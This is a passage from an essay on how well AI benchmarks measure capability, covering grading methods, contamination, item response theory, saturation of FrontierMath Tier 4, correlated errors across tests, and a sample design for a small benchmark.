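Hand grading is slow and partly subjective, but automatic grading is worse for work like this. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare AI work on 240 real freelance projects with a professional's. When the organisers tried AI judges instead, they ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the success rate that humans had. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a building, but the 3D model behind it was faulty, and a grader would have to open the model in the right software to notice. Human graders, however, may expect more than their colleagues deliver. METR's maintainers evidently did, and Epoch's employees might not score 100% either if someone graded their finished work without knowing who had done it.

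### Half a million lines in eleven days

Programmers have used the same families of models for projects far larger than anything in these benchmarks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days with one engineer supervising. The original had about 535,000 lines, while the average human fix in METR's sample changed about 17. Someone who looked only at METR's estimate of eight minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would not have predicted this, even allowing for the better models released since.

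Early testers of GPT-6 Astra were just as impressed. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens (fragments of text) on practical tasks and concluded that the model belongs to a new class of fully capable AI engineers.

These reports are good evidence that the rise in coding scores reflects a real gain in ability. Contamination can't explain the Bun port, because there was no Rust version of Bun to memorise. The reports are weaker evidence about how often such projects succeed. People write about the ports that worked, which inflates the apparent success rate, just as publishing only the best of many model versions inflates scores. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also owns Bun.

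A port is also unusually well suited to AI. The old program already defines what the new one should do, so a computer can check most of the work by running both. Epoch's research tasks have no reference like this, and the models struggled to tell good results from bad ones. The Pylint task falls in between, since its tests check for one solution though the problem has many.

Nobody could have reviewed the new Bun as closely as METR's maintainers reviewed their 17-line fixes. Reading 535,000 lines in 11 days, at ten hours a day, would require reading 81 lines a minute. The engineer had to rely largely on automatic tests, and METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI code that passes such tests. They objected largely to style, which matters little to Bun's users but a lot to whoever has to change the code later. Independent Rust programmers could review a random sample of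 the new code, mixed with human code of the same kind, to find out how much of it they would have merged.

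## Designing benchmarks that stay informative at the top

Designers can prevent many of these failures, although every remedy involves some trade-off, and many published benchmarks lack even the easy remedies. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models, and only 53% included evidence that they measured the intended ability. Most articles defined that ability, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 39% relied at least partly on questions that were easy to obtain.

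Benchmark questions can mislead when they are designed for convenience. The AIME, an American school mathematics contest, forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the ability precisely, keep unrelated skills such as output formatting from affecting the score, sample questions from the whole range of tasks, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse the errors and justify the benchmark's validity. The researchers apply this list to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They judge it generally valid for school mathematics but would add hidden questions and an error analysis. They are more cautious about treating its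 scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

The review didn't test whether benchmarks that follow this advice predict anything better. Its categories also involve judgement. On 46 articles that the team reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

### Keeping questions near the level of the best systems

A benchmark can rank the best systems only if it has questions that they sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong. Item response theory, a statistical model that psychologists developed for exams, shows how much each question contributes. It uses the same curve as Epoch AI's index, but gives each question, rather than each benchmark, its own difficulty and slope. The slope, a, is called the discrimination. If a system has a probability P of answering a question correctly, the question provides a² × P × (1 − P) of information about the system's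 ability, which is highest when the question's difficulty equals that ability. Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of the estimated ability is 1/√(total information).

Suppose one test has 40 questions of difficulty 0, another has 40 questions with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 4, and every question in both tests has a discrimination of 1.

| Ability of the system | Expected score on the first test | Standard error, first test | Standard error, second test |
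|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.19 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 3.2 | 0.93 |

Adding hard questions makes the second test far better at measuring an ability of 4, but it would need about twice as many questions to measure an ability of 0 as well as the first test does.

FrontierMath Tier 4 was useful for comparing the best models for little more than a year. FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. Tier 4, its hardest part, came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, written mostly by professors and postdocs. Each writer typically did a few weeks of research and condensed the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. The best model scored about 5% at launch, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra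 scored 97.6% and solved the only remaining problem that no model had solved before. Epoch then declared Tier 4 saturated, according to a Chinese news report, 新浪网's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

In between, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported 19% for Gemini 3 Pro and 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. The last column below shows how many problems of ideal difficulty, which the model would solve half the time, would provide as much information as the benchmark's problems. It treats all the benchmark's problems as equally hard.

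| Model | Score | Private problems | Equivalent number of ideal problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | About 5% | 48 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 48 | 29 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 48 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 48 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 41 | 23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | 41 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 41 | 4 |

Part of the jump from 38% to 83% may come from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7. If no model could get credit for those 19 problems, the highest possible score before the update was 62%. GPT-5.4 Pro would then have solved about three fifths of the problems for which it could get credit.

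Epoch's next test leaves models plenty of room to improve. FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures, all unsolved in August 2026, that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, within 72 hours and a budget of $300. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, while four other models solved none.

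The test therefore can't rank those four models. A model with a 3% chance of solving each conjecture would score zero 13% of the time. Astra's result is more solid, because in repeated attempts it solved one of its two conjectures in all six tries and the other in all four. Requiring formal proofs makes the grading reliable, but it also means the test partly measures skill in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to formalise.

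Adaptive testing covers a wide range of ability with fewer questions. The software updates its estimate of a system's ability after each answer and picks the next question to match. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) used 41 questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and came close to the ability estimates from all 5,600. It also reports that, of more than 3,000 models, 23% to 31% ranked over ten places higher or lower than they did by accuracy. Ten places is about a third of one percent of that list, so the two rankings may still agree closely.

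Adaptive testing helps least with the very best systems, because the software can't select questions harder than those already written. It also requires an estimate of each question's difficulty. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) explains that this estimate tends towards infinity when a question is much too hard or too easy for the systems tested, and that small samples make this more likely. Samples of top systems are small because only a few systems are near the top at any time.

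### Averaging tests, and the errors they share

A single test can also favour one system for reasons that have little to do with general ability. Hindustan Times reported that Gemini 4 Carbon beat both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra on a test of business workflows but lost to both on a coding test. Averaging scores across several tests reduces this problem.

Suppose each test correlates at 0.8 with ability. If scores, ability and error all have an SD of 1, then

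score = 0.8 × ability + 0.6 × error.

Averaging k tests leaves the ability part unchanged. If the errors are independent, their contribution to the variance falls from 0.36 to 0.36/k, so the average correlates with ability at

0.8 / √(0.64 + 0.36/k) = √(0.64k / (1 + 0.64(k − 1))).

Now suppose half of the error variance comes from a cause that all the tests share, such as one company's training data covering the material in every test unusually well. Averaging the scores then removes only the other half.

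| Tests averaged | Correlation with ability, independent errors | Correlation with ability, half the error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.88 |

If tests share half their error, combining even an unlimited number of them is no more accurate than combining two tests with independent errors. In Gwern's simulations, the top scorer among a hundred had an even chance of being the most able when scores had a 0.91 correlation with ability. Combining five tests with independent errors exceeds that correlation, but tests that share half their error cannot reach it, however many are combined.

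Shared errors are hard to notice because they make tests agree more. In this example, any two tests correlate at 0.64 when their errors are independent and at 0.82 when half the error is shared. A designer who treated agreement between tests as a sign of quality would choose the worse set. Averaging across benchmarks reduces only the errors that differ from one benchmark to the next. This limits the hope, described by Kearns, that many flawed benchmarks will together give a reliable estimate through the law of large numbers.

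Real benchmarks seem to share errors. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same answer format, ranked models more alike than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed better with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

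Desai and colleagues also found that tests of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated as strongly as tests of the same one. They suggest that these labels may not refer to distinguishable abilities. A strong general factor would produce the same pattern, so the tests aren't necessarily at fault. The results for answer format more clearly support measuring each ability in several formats, though this requires more questions and more ways of grading them. Removing errors caused by shared training data is harder, because the designer needs material that no company has trained on.

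### Private questions, renewed questions and retests

Keeping questions private, as with the ARC puzzles, protects the answers but doesn't prevent practice on similar material. FrontierMath offers a rough check of how much access matters, because OpenAI had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, while Epoch held back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those held back, the opposite of what memorised answers would produce. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all 290 problems but only 237 of the solutions, and the model scored 52% where OpenAI had the solution and 42% where it didn't.

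Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The 10-point gap has a standard error of about 8 points, so the data are compatible with either no benefit from access or a large one. GPT-6 Astra's later result is stronger evidence against memorisation. It scored 97.6%, or 40 of 41 problems, so it missed at most one of the problems that OpenAI couldn't see.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. FrontierMath came out in November 2024, but Epoch didn't publish the corrected version until 19 months later. Outsiders could have caught some of the errors sooner if they had been able to read the problems.

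Benchmark designers can compromise by publishing only a sample of their questions. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*, OpenAI published 160 science questions from a pool of more than 700 and kept the rest to check for contamination. This check works best if the published questions are a random sample. If OpenAI selected the best ones, scores on the published and unpublished questions could differ even without contamination.

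Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, raised the share of hidden questions in its main index from 20% to 45% in September 2026. Over the same versions, Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra shrank from five points to zero, according to *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. The change in the lead doesn't show that the public questions had favored Fable, because the company also removed a saturated test and added new ones. Fable's score fell from 66 to 53 in about a week, so readers couldn't compare scores from different versions.

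New questions directly test for memorisation. Bean and colleagues cite work in which models did significantly worse on fresh questions written to resemble GSM8K's, which probably indicates contamination. Some fields supply new test material on their own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a cybersecurity test that the company built from software vulnerabilities of the previous three months, because its models might have learned about older ones in training. For FrontierMath Erdős, the organisers can instead drop any conjecture that someone solved before a model's training data ends, but the test then gets smaller every year.

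Replacing a benchmark's questions makes it harder to track progress, since one batch may be easier than the last. Designers can link batches by keeping some old questions in each new version, or by running older systems on the new questions. Both methods cost money, and the first keeps some questions in use for longer.

Retesting the winner, for example with fresh votes on Chatbot Arena, removes the luck that helped it come first. Luck also affects benchmarks with fixed questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs and eight different problems in total, so four of the six were the same both times.

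A second run on the same questions corrects only for luck in the first run. If the questions happen to suit one system, or it has memorised some answers, it will keep its advantage. Retesting on new private questions deals with all three problems, but it doesn't remove the advantage of practice on similar questions, and it is the most expensive option.

### New tasks and real outcomes

Even secure questions may cover too little of what people mean by general ability. Tests of learning, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games, partly address this, but developers can prepare their models for these too, so designers eventually need new kinds of tasks as well as new examples. New kinds of tasks make results hard to compare with those from earlier years, and success at them may have little to do with the work people want done.

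Designers can also check scores against real outcomes, but they have to include comparisons among the best systems, because a benchmark that separates good models from poor ones may be little help in choosing among the good ones. Suppose scores correlate at 0.9 with success at work across all systems, and the standard deviation of scores among the leading systems is only 30% as large. The range restriction formula then gives a correlation of 0.53 among the leaders.

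Ten leading systems would be too few to measure this. If their scores correlated at 0.53 with success at work, the 95% interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.87. A more practical test is to give two leading systems the same few hundred jobs and see whether the one with the higher benchmark score does better. That answers the question most buyers have, but it is slow enough that the companies may have released new models before the results arrive.

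### Whether scores need an account of mechanisms

In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, Raphaël Millière objects to treating any test score as proof of intelligence. He argues that companies such as OpenAI use high scores on behavioural tests to suggest that their systems are intelligent, but behaviour alone can reveal only so much. In his view, researchers would have to uncover the mechanisms that produce the behaviour to demonstrate intelligence.

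Two systems can reach the same answer in very different ways, and a benchmark score doesn't show the difference. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved three of its problems, but they had relied on correct assumptions without properly justifying them. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

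One reply is that users need predictions of performance, not explanations. Kearns notes that people care whether a system can do mathematics because that determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children. A company can test several systems on its own past tax returns and choose the most accurate one without knowing how any of them works. Psychologists likewise used IQ scores to predict achievement for most of a century while disagreeing about what causes g.

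This reply is convincing when the future work resembles the test. It is weaker when a system will face unfamiliar tasks or when nobody can check its results. Testers have long experience of how people with similar scores behave, but little experience with a new AI system. In those cases, knowing that the system depends on a shortcut would improve the prediction. Often a new question on which the shortcut fails would expose it more easily, so studying mechanisms matters most when designers don't know which questions to ask.

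### A specification for a small benchmark

Suppose a group of research organisations wants to know which AI system is best at finding mistakes in data analyses. The hypothetical design below uses numbers to show what such a test could and couldn't establish.

If one leading system scores clearly higher than another on the benchmark, we can infer only that it will find more of the errors that change an analysis's conclusion when it works alone for an hour with a $20 budget. The score is not evidence of how well the system designs studies or of its general ability.

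Twelve organisations each supply 15 unpublished analyses, 180 in all. In 150 of them, staff found a real error that changed the conclusion. The other 30 have no known error, and a system loses credit if it reports one. The analyses are split equally among spreadsheets, computer code and written reports. The organisers accept an analysis only if two specialists who haven't seen the answer both reach the right verdict. If preparing and checking each analysis takes two working days, the whole set takes one person about a year and a half.

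The organisers run a trial and choose analyses on which the leading systems average about 30%, including some that none of them can solve. They then discard the trial results and test every system again, because some of the failures were bad luck and counting them would make the systems look worse than they are.

The main set has 120 analyses, and the other 60 stay in reserve. Each developer must name one version before testing and can't withdraw its score. Every system attempts each analysis three times, and the organisers publish the average, the cost and the results for each format. If two systems get different results on 30% of the analyses, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about √(0.3/120), or 5 points. Averaging three attempts lowers this error somewhat, but similarities between analyses from the same organisation raise it. The organisers name a leader only if it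 is more than 10 points ahead.

The top three systems then take the reserve set. For a system that scores around 50%, chance alone produces a typical difference of 8 points between the two sets, so the retest can reveal a drop of 16 points or more, but not a small advantage from luck or contamination. Once a year, the organisations also give these systems 200 new analyses that staff haven't checked yet, and count the errors that staff later confirm.

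Every six months, the organisers replace 30 analyses in the main set and publish the ones they removed, so that outsiders can look for mistakes. They use the remaining 90 to link the new scores to the earlier ones.

The organisers stop ranking systems once the top three average more than 85%. At that level, a question of typical difficulty provides about half as much information as it would at 50%. They also stop if a system with a clear lead on the benchmark finds no more errors in the yearly check than its rivals. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 31% to above 83% in well under a year, partly because of corrections, so this ranking might not last long either. Once ranking stops, the benchmark could still show whether a cheaper system meets a minimum standard.
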